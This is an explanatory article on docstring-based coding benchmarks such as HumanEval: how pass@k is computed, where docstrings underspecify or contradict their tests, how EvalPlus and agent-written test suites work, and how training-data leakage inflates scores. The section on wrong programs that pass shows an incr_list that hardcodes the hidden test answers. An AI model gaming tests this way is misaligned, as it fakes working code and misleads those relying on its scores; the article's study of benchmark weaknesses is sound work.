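# Docstrings as specifications for testing code models, and how test leakage distorts the results

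## What a docstring is and how a code model is tested on one

A docstring is a short description, in ordinary language, that a programmer places inside a function to explain what the function does. Since 2021, docstrings have also served as test questions for AI models that write code. A researcher gives the model a docstring, the model writes the function, and a computer runs the function through checks that the model did not see. The model's score is the share of problems it solves. That score means little unless the checks match the docstring's description of a correct program and the model was not exposed to the problems or their answers during training. Such exposure is called leakage, and it can raise a score without any gain in skill.

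AI companies use coding scores in safety decisions. Under its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI measures what a model can do in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets safeguards accordingly. Distorted scores misinform these decisions. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI concluded that gains on this widely used coding benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it the models had seen in training.

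### Functions, docstrings and tests

A function is a named piece of a program that takes input and returns a result. For example, a function might take a list of prices and return their total. Once it is written, programmers can use it by name elsewhere in the program without thinking about how it works.

Most of the tests discussed here use Python, where a function begins with its signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. The docstring comes next, between triple quotation marks, followed by the body, which contains the instructions the function carries out. The docstring does not affect what the function computes. Programmers write it so that other people can understand what the function does faster than they could by reading the code.

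A small example comes from HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced at OpenAI and that set the pattern for most later docstring tests. The problem concerns a function called incr_list:

```
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1.
    (two worked examples stand here)
    """
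```

The first line is the signature, which gives the function one input, a list named l. The docstring specifies that the function should return the list with every number increased by one. In its first example, the list 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4, and the second example does the same with nine numbers. The model has to write the missing function body.

The problem's author has also written a correct body for the function, called the reference implementation. In OpenAI's published data file, it is a single line, `return [(e + 1) for e in l]`, which adds one to each element `e` of the list and returns the results in a new list.

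The same file holds the unit tests. A unit test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. The incr_list problem has three. The first checks that an empty list returns an empty list, and the second checks that 3, 2, 1 becomes 4, 3, 2. The third uses a list of nine numbers that differs from the docstring's second example in only one place. These hidden tests determine the score, and the model has no access to them while it writes the code.

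A specification is whatever determines which programs count as correct answers to a task. In a docstring test, the model must rely on the docstring as its specification, but the tests determine whether its program passes. For incr_list, the docstring and the tests agree closely enough that the distinction hardly matters, though ordinary language is often less exact.

### Why a model trained on public code can answer a docstring

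The code models discussed here are language models. A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the function's numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that come next in a large body of text receive higher probabilities. To write, the computer draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a different answer each time.

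The model learns to respond to docstrings from the layout of its training data, although this procedure doesn't treat them specially. In public code, a function's body usually follows its docstring, so a model that has learned to continue code tends to follow a docstring with a body that fits it. Chen and colleagues had noticed that GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, could already write simple programs from docstrings although nobody had trained it specifically for code. They wanted to know how well a specialised model would do.

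*Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021) describes OpenAI's model Codex, whose name the company has since reused for a software agent launched in May 2025. In May 2020, the team collected Python files from 54 million public repositories, or project folders, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They removed files that were probably machine-generated or had abnormally long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. They then continued training GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on this code, a step known as fine-tuning. To the team's surprise, starting from a model already trained on English did not improve the final result, though training converged faster.

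The team also built a second version, Codex-S, by fine-tuning Codex further on problems laid out in HumanEval's format of signature, docstring and solution. They took about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview-preparation sites, using each problem statement as the docstring. They also ran the automated checks of open-source projects and recorded each function's inputs and outputs, which produced roughly 40,000 more problems with unit tests.

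A model trained on much of GitHub is hard to test with problems copied from the web, because its training data may well include the solutions, and it could pass by recalling them. Chen and colleagues noted, for example, that more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and that those problems made up part of APPS, another benchmark from the same year.

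HumanEval consists of 164 problems, each with a signature, a docstring, a reference body and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The problems require language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms and simple mathematics, and some resemble easy questions from a programming job interview. According to the card that accompanies the dataset, the problems were written by hand to keep them out of the training sets of code models (OpenAI, 2022). The team acknowledged that this precaution had limits. A person who writes a new problem about prime numbers or palindromes cannot be sure that nobody has posed it before. The precaution also covered only models trained before OpenAI published the benchmark, since copies could spread across the web afterward.

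### One problem from prompt to score

To test Codex on incr_list, the team first assembled the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. It contained the signature and the docstring with its two examples, but not the reference body or the three tests.

The model then produced a completion token by token. Because Codex only continues text, it would go on after finishing the function body to write another function or a few stray commands. The team therefore cut the output at the first new line that began with `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`. This works because Python indents the body of a function, so a line that starts at the left margin with one of these markers lies outside it.

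One completion that Codex wrote for `incr_list` was `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. To judge it, the testing software joins the prompt, the completion and the hidden tests into one program and runs it. The empty list comes back empty, `[3, 2, 1]` becomes `[4, 3, 2]`, and the nine-number list is also correct, so the completion passes. If any of the three checks had failed, the completion would have failed. *human eval*, the software OpenAI released for this testing, records each run as "passed", "failed" or "timed out".

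Running code that no one has read is risky. A model trained on public repositories may reproduce malicious code, since GitHub contains some, and a program that is only faulty can also damage files. OpenAI ran the generated programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer and the network. The sandbox used gVisor, which imitates the host machine's resources so that the program never touches the real ones, and firewall rules that blocked nearly all connections. In the public release, OpenAI disabled the line that executes the generated code, so that users would have to find it and read the warning beside it before running anything.

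The procedure has changed little since. Today's chat models take an instruction, whereas the original Codex took a text to continue. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, therefore adds a sentence before the signature and docstring that tells the model to implement the function fully and answer only with code. It too requires a sandbox. The version of *HumanEval* in Inspect Evals, a library that the UK government's AI testers maintain, follows the official implementation and also isolates the model's code.

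### Why testers run the program instead of comparing its text

Before 2021, researchers mostly graded code models the way they graded translation software, by comparing the output with a reference text. The usual measure was BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that the two texts share. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a framework for documenting AI evaluations, calls this approach reference-based and distinguishes it from execution-based scoring, in which the computer runs the output to see whether it works.

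Comparing text works poorly because a task has many correct programs. Codex's completion for incr_list differs from the reference only in a variable name and a pair of brackets, which don't affect the result. The texts differ more in a harder HumanEval problem, where the prompt contains a function that encodes a string by splitting it into groups of three characters and moving the first character of each group to the end, so that "abc" becomes "bca". The model has to write the decoder. OpenAI's reference solution is one line that applies the encoding twice more, because three rotations return three letters to their original order. A correct answer from Codex instead split the string into groups again and moved the last character of each to the front. The two programs return the same results but have little text in common. Meanwhile, a program for incr_list that subtracts one instead of adding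 one differs from the reference by a single character but is wrong on every non-empty list.

To check whether this mattered in practice, Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for all the HumanEval answers of the 12-billion-parameter Codex against the reference implementations, then compared the scores of answers that passed the tests with those that failed. In the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

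Other researchers had already used the alternative, functional correctness, to judge code translated between programming languages and code generated from pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The team argued for extending it to docstrings partly because programmers judge code this way themselves, since a change usually has to pass a project's unit tests before the project accepts it. Tests also run automatically, so the team could check 200 answers per problem. When it trained a model for the opposite task, writing a docstring for a given function, it had no tests to run and had to grade 1,640 docstrings by hand, ten for each problem.

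Tests based on execution work only for things a computer can run, and a few tests cover only part of a program's behaviour, so some wrong programs will pass.

### Counting successes with pass@k

A model can give different answers to the same problem, so a single attempt per problem gives a noisy score. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes every test for a problem, averaged over all problems.

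The direct way to measure it would be to draw exactly k answers for each problem and see whether any of them passes. Kulal and colleagues did this in 2019, but the result depends a good deal on luck. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n of answers, 200 in their case, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The denominator counts all the groups of k answers that one could pick from the n, and the numerator counts the groups made up entirely of failures. Their ratio is the share of groups with no success in them, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one.

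Suppose a model gives five answers to a problem and two of them pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. There are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to pick two of the five answers. Three answers failed, so C(3, 2) = 3 of those pairs contain no passing answer. The estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70.

The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a lower pass@2 because it allows the same failed answer to be picked twice, as if the tester put each answer back before drawing the next. Two of the five answers passed, so the chance of a failure is about 0.6, the chance of two failures in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the formula gives a pass@2 of 0.64.

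The better figure is 0.70. If the model's true chance of success were exactly 0.4, then 0.64 would be correct, but the tester has only an estimate from five tries, and the errors in that estimate do not cancel once the formula raises the estimated failure rate to a power. For example, a model that solves a problem three times in ten on average has a true pass@2 of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. If a tester repeated the five-answer experiment many times, the simple formula would average about 0.47, while the formula with C would average 0.51.

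The reason is that any k separate answers are independent attempts. If each has probability p of success, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The ratio C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) is an average over all possible picks of k answers, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, which makes it an unbiased estimator. The simple formula underestimates pass@k on average, and Chen and colleagues found that it still does so even with more than five times as many answers as k. The unbiased formula needs at least k answers, and OpenAI's software does not report pass@k with fewer.

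The choice of k changes what the score means. Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 100 answers passes the hidden tests, but a programmer usually doesn't have those tests to identify the right answer. Codex-S solved 77.5% of the problems by this measure. When the team instead picked one of the 100 answers without running the tests, choosing the one whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model, the figure was 44.5%.

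Testers also have to choose the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best value was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred attempts are more likely to include a correct one when they vary. Many recent studies avoid this choice by always taking the most probable token and scoring a single answer. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for example, reports pass@1 this way on HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with many more tests per problem.

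### The scores in 2021 and in 2026

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI tested its own models and GPT-J, an outside model with 6 billion parameters.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | not given |
| GPT-J | 11.4% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | 37.7% | 77.5% |

(The paper's detailed results put the pass@100 of Codex slightly higher, at 72.3%.)

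Exposure to code seems to account for much of the spread. About 8% of GPT-J's training data was code from GitHub, and the model did about as well as a Codex model one-twentieth its size. The problems varied widely in difficulty. A single answer from the largest Codex model had a 90% chance of passing on incr_list and a 0.5% chance on the decoding problem. Long instructions were particularly hard. The team built artificial docstrings by chaining simple steps, such as converting a string to lower case and then removing every third character, and each added step cut the pass rate by a factor of two or three.

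Five years later, the top models solve nearly every problem in HumanEval, and CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, describes the benchmark as largely saturated. It lists OpenAI's o4-mini first with a pass@1 of 97.3%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's o3-mini, both at 96.3%, while GPT-5 has 95.1%. Each of the 164 problems is worth about 0.6 percentage points, so o4-mini leaves four or five unsolved and leads GPT-5 by less than four. Differences that small are weak evidence of which model writes better code.

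None of those models is among the newest, and developers now advertise other tests. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review from October 2026, lists headline coding scores for recent releases, including 95% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs faults in existing software projects, and 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

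Researchers still copy HumanEval's design for specialised subjects, and there too the leading models score close together. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) tested 15 models on an adaptation for programming quantum computers. The best pass@1 was 98.7% on the standard problems and 63.8% on a harder set, and the gap between the top two models was not statistically significant on either. Repeated sampling had raised Codex's score from 28.8% to 70.2%, but going from one answer to five raised the strongest models' scores by at most about six points. GPT-6 Astra gained nothing on three of the four suites that the study scored by running code.

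## What a docstring specifies and what it leaves open

How well a docstring test works depends on how much the docstring's English specifies. Many docstrings specify nearly everything a test could check, but some leave some behavior for the reader to decide, and at least one in HumanEval contradicts itself.

### A specification as a set of programs

One can treat a specification as the set of programs that satisfy it. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) take this view in *TestSuiteBench* when they prepare written specifications for whole applications. They start from the set of programs that pass an application's tests, then revise the specification until roughly the same programs satisfy it.

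The specification of a single function fixes the set D of inputs the function has to handle and, for each input x in D, the set A(x) of acceptable outputs. A program f is correct if f(x) belongs to A(x) for every x in D. Often A(x) contains only one value. For example, given the list 3, 2, 1, incr_list may return only 4, 3, 2. Sometimes A(x) contains several values. HumanEval's find_zero takes the coefficients of a polynomial and returns a point where the polynomial equals zero. A polynomial can have many such points, so programs that return different ones can all be correct.

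Docstrings often leave edge cases unspecified. The docstring of HumanEval's longest, which returns the longest string in a list, specifies that the function returns the first string if there is a tie and None if the list is empty. The docstring of max_element describes the function only as returning the maximum of a list, which an empty list doesn't have. HumanEval's reference solution crashes on an empty list because it begins by looking up the first element, but a program that returned None would be just as defensible. Both programs pass because the hidden tests don't include an empty list. The gap would do harm if a test required one of the two behaviours.

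A function can also have effects besides returning a value. The docstring of `incr_list` does not rule out overwriting the original list and returning it. A program that does this passes all three hidden tests, but it can break code that still needs the original values.

Chen and colleagues counted a docstring from Codex-D, their docstring-writing model, as correct only if it "uniquely and accurately specifies the code body". Codex-D met this standard on 20.3% of first attempts, while Codex-S, which writes code from docstrings, produced correct code on 32.2% at the same temperature. A common fault in the docstrings was a missing detail, such as the number of decimal places in the answer.

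A small detail in the docstring can decide whether a program passes. In one HumanEval problem, the program takes the three sides of a triangle and returns its area. For sides of 4, 8 and 5, the area is about 8.1815, and the hidden test checks for 8.18. The docstring requires rounding to two decimal places. Without that phrase, a program could follow the docstring, return the more exact figure and fail.

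### The case for docstrings and its weak points

Researchers were pairing docstrings with code before HumanEval. CodeSearchNet, a 2019 dataset, collected functions from public projects with their documentation. PyMT5, a 2020 model, learned to write Python functions from docstrings and docstrings from functions. HumanEval kept the pairing and added hidden tests.

The arguments for using docstrings as test questions are true up to a point. Public code contains many docstrings followed by the matching function bodies, so a model can write a function from a docstring without training designed for the test. Docstrings are also short and resemble what users type into coding tools. Once a signature has fixed the function's name and inputs, a computer can test the model's code.

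A docstring in public code may not fully specify the function it describes. Programmers often write it after the code, as a reminder to colleagues of what the code does, so they can leave out whatever the code makes plain. Chen and colleagues noted that developers tend to spend less time on docstrings than on code. Codex-D, which was trained on such material, produced docstrings like "I just found this function online". A benchmark author writes each docstring so that someone could implement the function from it alone. HumanEval therefore tests models on docstrings written with more care than many of those in their training data.

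The claim about special training is also too broad, because GPT-3 solved no HumanEval problems. The later gains came from fine-tuning on code and, for Codex-S, on practice problems in the benchmark's format.

Some of the prompts in those practice problems also underspecified their function, so a valid solution could fail the tests. Chen and colleagues drew 100 answers per problem from Codex and discarded the problem if none passed, reasoning that it was either ambiguous or too hard. This crude filter cannot separate ambiguity from difficulty, and it keeps an ambiguous problem if even one of the 100 answers happens to match the author's intention.

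Docstring tests resembled real use more closely in 2021 than they do now. A descendant of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which completed code as the user typed, and a programmer could request a function by writing its signature and docstring. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that even then, real programming involved repeated attempts and repairs. They also distinguished low-level specifications, which closely constrain a single piece of code, from high-level requirements, which leave the programmer to work out the details before writing any code. Docstring tests use low-level specifications. HumanEval's prompts run from 115 to about 1,360 characters, including the signature, whereas the application specifications of Egashira and colleagues have a median length of 5,635 words.

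Short docstrings made it practical to write HumanEval's 164 problems by hand, but the model has to guess any condition that the author omits. More structure can help. BigCodeBench, a 2024 benchmark whose tasks call on existing software libraries, uses docstrings with separate sections for the inputs, the return value, the errors to raise, the libraries to use and an example. HumanEval has no such template. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) analyzed its prompts in *PromptResponse* and found that 160 of the 164 contain examples, 16 contain an extra note and only two list their inputs separately. Two prompts give examples that do not match the function's signature, and another still opens with a reminder to add more test cases.

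Automatic testing is probably the best reason to use docstrings. Chen and colleagues pointed to test-driven development, in which programmers turn each requirement into a test before they write the code. But not every requirement in a docstring becomes a test. The docstring for HumanEval's fib4 requires an efficient program for computing a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. The tests go no further than position 12, which even a very inefficient program reaches instantly, so they do not check efficiency.

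### Signatures, examples, contracts and bug reports

In a docstring test the English description comes with a signature and usually some examples, and each narrows the set of correct programs differently.

The signature of incr_list fits any function that accepts a list. The name strongly hints at its purpose, since "incr" commonly abbreviates "increment". Other HumanEval function names, such as solution, give no hint. Codex-D sometimes relied so heavily on a function's name that it described a problem unrelated to the function's code.

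An input-output example rules out only the programs that return something else on that input. A program that stores the two answers from incr_list's docstring and returns zero for all other lists satisfies both examples, and only the docstring's English sentence excludes it.

A formal contract states conditions that a computer can check. A precondition restricts the inputs, and a postcondition relates the output to the input. For incr_list, the postcondition would be that the output has the same length as the input and each element is one greater than the input element in the same position. This check works on any list without a reference implementation, but someone has to write it.

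Models can attempt to translate a docstring into a contract. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 project, nl2postcond, that scored a model's postconditions by whether the reference implementation satisfied them on the test inputs and by what share of incorrect programs they rejected. Volunteers are also working through HumanEval in Lean, a language with computer-checkable proofs, so that a solution can come with an exact statement of correctness and a proof of it. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the English.

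Unlike a docstring, a bug report describes a symptom, such as a wrong total when a shopping basket is empty, and leaves the intended behaviour implicit, as Zhong and colleagues observe of the reports in SWE-bench. The model must infer what the program should have done and find where in the project it goes wrong.

### Examples that settle the meaning, and one that is wrong

The HumanEval function `solution` takes a list of integers and returns "the sum of all of the odd elements that are in even positions". Python counts positions from 0, while people usually count from 1, and the sentence doesn't specify which to use. The docstring's first example gives 12 as the answer for the list 5, 8, 7, 1, which is correct only when counting from 0.

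| First position counts as | Elements in even positions | Odd elements among them | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 7 | 5 and 7 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

The example therefore shows that positions are counted from 0. The other two examples confirm this. Five threes give 9, where counting from 1 would give 6, and the list 30, 13, 24, 321 gives 0, where counting from 1 would give 334. The author could easily have picked an example that fits both readings, such as the list 2, 4, which gives 0 either way because it has no odd elements. Even with three useful examples, a single answer from the largest Codex model had only a 17% chance of passing.

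HumanEval's median problem is harder to interpret because one of its examples contradicts its description. The docstring requires the median of the elements in a list, which is the middle value once they are in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of elements. The first example correctly gives 3 as the median of 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. The second gives 15.0 as the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20. In order, these numbers are −10, 4, 6, 10, 20, 1000, so the two middle values are 6 and 10, and the median is 8.

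No program can satisfy the docstring literally, because its sentence requires 8 for this list and its example requires 15. A program could match both examples by ignoring the sentence and averaging the fourth and fifth sorted values, 10 and 20, instead of the third and fourth, but it would not compute a median. The better answer is 8, since "median" has a fixed meaning outside the docstring and nothing suggests that the author wanted to change it. The hidden tests use the same list and check for 8.0, so a model has to disregard the example in its prompt to pass.

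No simple rule of precedence works for both problems. A model that always followed the examples would fail on the median, and one that ignored them would have only Python's convention to go on for even positions. People resolve such conflicts by judging which mistake the author is more likely to have made or by asking the author, but a model in this kind of test can't ask.

Wrong examples seem to be rare. *The Fault in our Stars* (2024), a study of prompt quality in code benchmarks, found them in about 1% of HumanEval's prompts, or one or two problems. Even this count involves judgement. One prompt that the study marks as wrong has a blank line where the expected result should be None. But many HumanEval examples imitate Python's interactive mode, which prints nothing when a result is None, so the blank line is arguably right.

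### What happens when the docstring changes

If a model fails on a docstring, the problem may lie in the model or in the docstring. Experiments that vary the docstring can help show which, although some change more than intended.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on docstrings that chained together steps from a set of 13, each with one line of English and one line of code. Each added step cut the pass rate by a factor of two or three. At a factor of two, five extra steps divide the pass rate by 32. The team saw this as a weakness of the model, because a person who can carry out two steps in a row should be able to carry out any number.

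Some of the loss may come from ambiguous English. One step removes "every third character", and its code deletes the first, fourth and seventh characters. It turns "abcdef" into "bcef", but most readers would delete the c and the f and get "abde". Another step makes every other character upper case without specifying whether to start with the first or the second. If a model had an even chance of guessing the intended reading, each ambiguous step would halve the pass rate on its own. Most of the 13 steps are clearer, so misreading is unlikely to explain the whole decline, but the pass rates don't separate the two causes.

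A separate example from the same team is clearer because its docstring permits only one reading. It requires a function of four numbers, x, y, z and w, that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. Codex adjusted x and y correctly but left w unchanged and returned only z times w, so the fault lies with the model.

Other researchers have kept the task fixed and changed the wording. ReCode, a benchmark from 2022, altered docstrings and other parts of the prompt in ways meant to preserve the meaning, to see whether models still produced working code. In July 2025, Thureck and colleagues ran a similar experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using five versions of HumanEval. Three kept the original wording but formatted it as JSON, Markdown or YAML. For another, a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, rewrote each docstring to make it clearer and more helpful. GPT-4o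 answered every problem ten times in each version, for a total of 8,200 answers.

| Version | Average pass rate | Problems with all ten answers correct | Problems with all ten answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% | 79.9% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Original | 88.6% | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 73.2% | 5.5% |
| Rewritten by the small model | 74.8% | 63.4% | 18.3% |

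The layout made little difference, but the rewriting lowered the score by almost 14 points. Thureck and colleagues describe all five versions as identical in meaning, but the last column gives some reason to doubt this. GPT-4o failed all ten attempts on six problems with the original docstrings and on thirty with the rewritten ones. If the new wording had only made the model less reliable, more problems would probably show a mixture of right and wrong answers. Consistent failure fits better with a docstring that now describes a different function or has lost a detail the tests check. HumanEval's original wording may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, which would raise scores on the versions that kept it.

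Researchers have also deliberately removed information from docstrings. HumanEvalComm, a 2024 variant of HumanEval, includes a vaguer version of the problem has_close_elements. The original docstring requires a check for two numbers closer together than a given threshold, while the new one requires only two numbers "meeting a certain condition". HumanEvalComm also renames the function candidate, which removes another clue. Almost any program that returns true or false would satisfy the new sentence on its own, so the sensible response is to ask what the condition is.

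A model has to notice a gap in a docstring before it can ask about it. The best recent evidence on this concerns descriptions of research methods, which are longer than docstrings but fail in similar ways. In *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count a description as incomplete if two competent people could make materially different choices about the core method and there is no evidence of which one the author intended. They gathered 163 real gaps from attempts to reproduce published work and from questions programmers posted about research code, and added 497 artificial ones.

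Ma and colleagues tested 13 models, and the best located and correctly described only 9.6% of the real gaps in the descriptions. When the gap was pointed out, the best model proposed a suitable question or a suitable place to look for the answer 80.6% of the time. Supplying the missing information raised the share of descriptions that were ready to implement from 14% to 98%. A model that misses a gap will usually fill it without comment, so in a docstring test its program may or may not match the author's guess.

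### Whether agents can turn a specification into tests

Benchmark designers increasingly use AI agents to convert specifications into tests. These agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks in many steps. Egashira and colleagues measured how well agents write these tests.

Their benchmark consists of 165 open-source command-line applications, each with a working program and a reference test suite, typically of several hundred tests. A coding agent wrote a detailed specification from those tests, and the team had it revised until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures in trial test suites. Agents also made an average of 74 faulty copies of each program, called mutants, that each break a single requirement. For 73% of these mutants, only one test in the reference suite fails.

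Each agent receives only the specification and writes a complete test suite. Egashira and colleagues first run the suite on the original program and discard any test that fails, because otherwise a suite that rejected every program would get a perfect score. They then count the mutants that fail at least one of the remaining tests. In a separate trial, the same agents write the application from the same specification.

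| Model | Mutants caught | Tests that pass on the original program | Reference tests passed by the agent's own application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The best agents could build most of an application from its specification, but their tests missed nearly half or more of the planted faults. An unclear specification does not seem to be the reason. When GPT-5.6 Sol also had the original program to experiment with, more of its tests were valid, but the share of faults it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Its test suites were too small, with about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites, and they skipped combinations of inputs. In one application,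 a search command was supposed to accept several files, but the planted fault made it ignore the second. Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Opus used two and caught it. More computation helped somewhat, as Sol caught 31.3% of faults at its low reasoning setting and 46.5% at its highest.

Poor documentation makes writing tests much harder. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their own specification with the developers' text for 30 applications with extensive official documentation, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. It wrote 40% fewer tests, and fewer of those were valid. The higher scores in the table therefore depend on unusually complete specifications, and agents would probably do worse with ordinary ones. Many of the mutants are narrow by design, though, so a suite that misses them might still catch the cruder faults that programmers often make.

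A test suite can also reject programs that the specification allows. Zhong and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. Four agents wrote checks for each task from a written requirement and a reference implementation. The researchers ran the checks on a program that broke the requirement and on others that satisfied it. No agent's checks classified every program correctly on more than 63% of tasks, and the checks rejected a correct program on 15% to 27% of tasks.

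The agents seemed to judge programs partly by the reference implementation. To test this, Zhong and colleagues repeated 100 of the tasks with a faulty program as the reference, although the agents were still instructed to judge by the written requirement. Every agent did worse. Claude Opus 5 judged all the programs correctly on 52 of the tasks with a sound reference, but on only 21 with a faulty one.

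## When passing the tests and meeting the specification come apart

The checks that agents wrote for Zhong and colleagues sometimes passed programs that violated the written requirement and sometimes rejected programs that satisfied it. Test suites written by people make both errors, often enough on several well-known benchmarks to change scores by many points.

### Two errors a test suite can make

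A program either meets the specification or doesn't, and it either passes the tests or doesn't, which gives four combinations.

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification | Correct program, scored as correct | Correct program, scored as wrong |
| Breaks the specification | Wrong program, scored as correct | Wrong program, scored as wrong |

Wrong programs pass when a test suite has low coverage, so that no test exercises the behaviour they get wrong. Correct programs fail when a test is over-strict, accepting only one answer or design where the specification allows several, or when it checks an unstated requirement, which the specification neither states nor implies. These two categories can overlap. For example, if a test calls a function by a name that the specification never mentions, reviewers could classify the problem as either.

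A test runs the program on some input x and accepts certain outputs. The test is fair if x is in D, the set of inputs the function has to handle, and the test accepts every output in A(x), the set of acceptable outputs for x. A program that fails a fair test must be wrong, because its output is outside A(x). If all the tests are fair, they never reject a correct program, but they can still accept a wrong one.

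No finite suite can rule that error out when D is infinite, because some program will always be right on the tested inputs and wrong elsewhere. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by agents, describes the set of programs that pass a suite as far larger than the set that meets the specification, since the tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs. Adding tests can therefore only make the error less likely. The designer can, however, avoid over-strictness in principle by accepting more outputs or adding the missing condition to the specification.

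Tests can be hidden and still be fair. *Relic* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, gives the rule in its audit of benchmarks that designers may hide test inputs but not requirements. If the specification asks a program to read all valid files in JSON, a common data format, then a JSON file the model has never seen is a fair test. If the specification lists JSON and CSV but the tests also include YAML, a third format, the designer has added a hidden requirement.

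### Wrong programs that pass

The following version of incr_list passes all three of HumanEval's hidden tests:

```
def incr_list(l: list):
    if l == [3, 2, 1]:
        return [4, 3, 2]
    if l == [5, 2, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123]:
        return [6, 3, 6, 3, 4, 4, 10, 1, 124]
    return []
```

The function stores the answers to the two non-empty tests and returns an empty list for everything else, so it is wrong for every list outside the tests. A model is unlikely to write this without having seen the tests, but code with unintentional mistakes can also pass, because the tests leave other inputs unchecked.

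Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval. The function `common` should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements but then converted them to a set, a Python collection that drops repeats and does not keep order. For numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, the set happens to come out in order, so the program passed HumanEval's tests. When both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

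To find out how many wrong programs HumanEval was accepting, the team built EvalPlus, a system that generates extra tests. They first gave ChatGPT a problem's reference implementation and some of its existing test inputs, and asked for interesting new ones. ChatGPT produced good inputs, including ones with a special structure such as palindromes, but it was too slow and expensive to produce many. A simpler program therefore made more by altering ChatGPT's inputs. It changed an integer by one, removed or repeated an item in a list, or cut a piece out of a string.

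Altered inputs can fall outside D, where a docstring defines no right answer. Liu and colleagues wrote a precondition for each problem, such as requiring a number to be positive, and discarded any input that broke it. Without this step, the extra tests could easily have been unfair. For example, a generator could have tried max_element on an empty list, which crashes the reference solution, and the suite would have failed any program that behaved differently.

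Finally, EvalPlus ran the reference implementation and the model's program on every remaining input and compared the results. The new benchmark, HumanEval+, had an average of 764.1 tests per problem. The team counted an average of 9.6 in the original HumanEval, while OpenAI gave a figure of 7.7.

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models on both HumanEval and HumanEval+. The largest drops in pass@k on HumanEval+ ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Typical drops were smaller, and these models are now obsolete. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, two models with public weights, scored no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+. Weak tests can therefore produce the wrong ranking as well as inflated scores.

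Running hundreds of tests on every answer takes time, so the team also made a smaller suite with about 16 tests per problem. They kept tests that ran parts of the code no other test reached, caught planted bugs, or exposed wrong answers from other models. The small suite was almost as effective as the full one, which suggests that the choice of inputs matters much more than their number.

EvalPlus's main weakness is that it uses the reference implementation as its standard of correctness. Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. Adding tests to such a problem would only reject more correct programs, unless someone repaired the reference first. Comparing outputs also fails when A(x) contains several values. For find_zero, which may return any point where a polynomial equals zero, a fair test has to check that the polynomial equals zero at the program's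 answer instead of comparing that answer with the reference solution's.

### Bug reports as specifications

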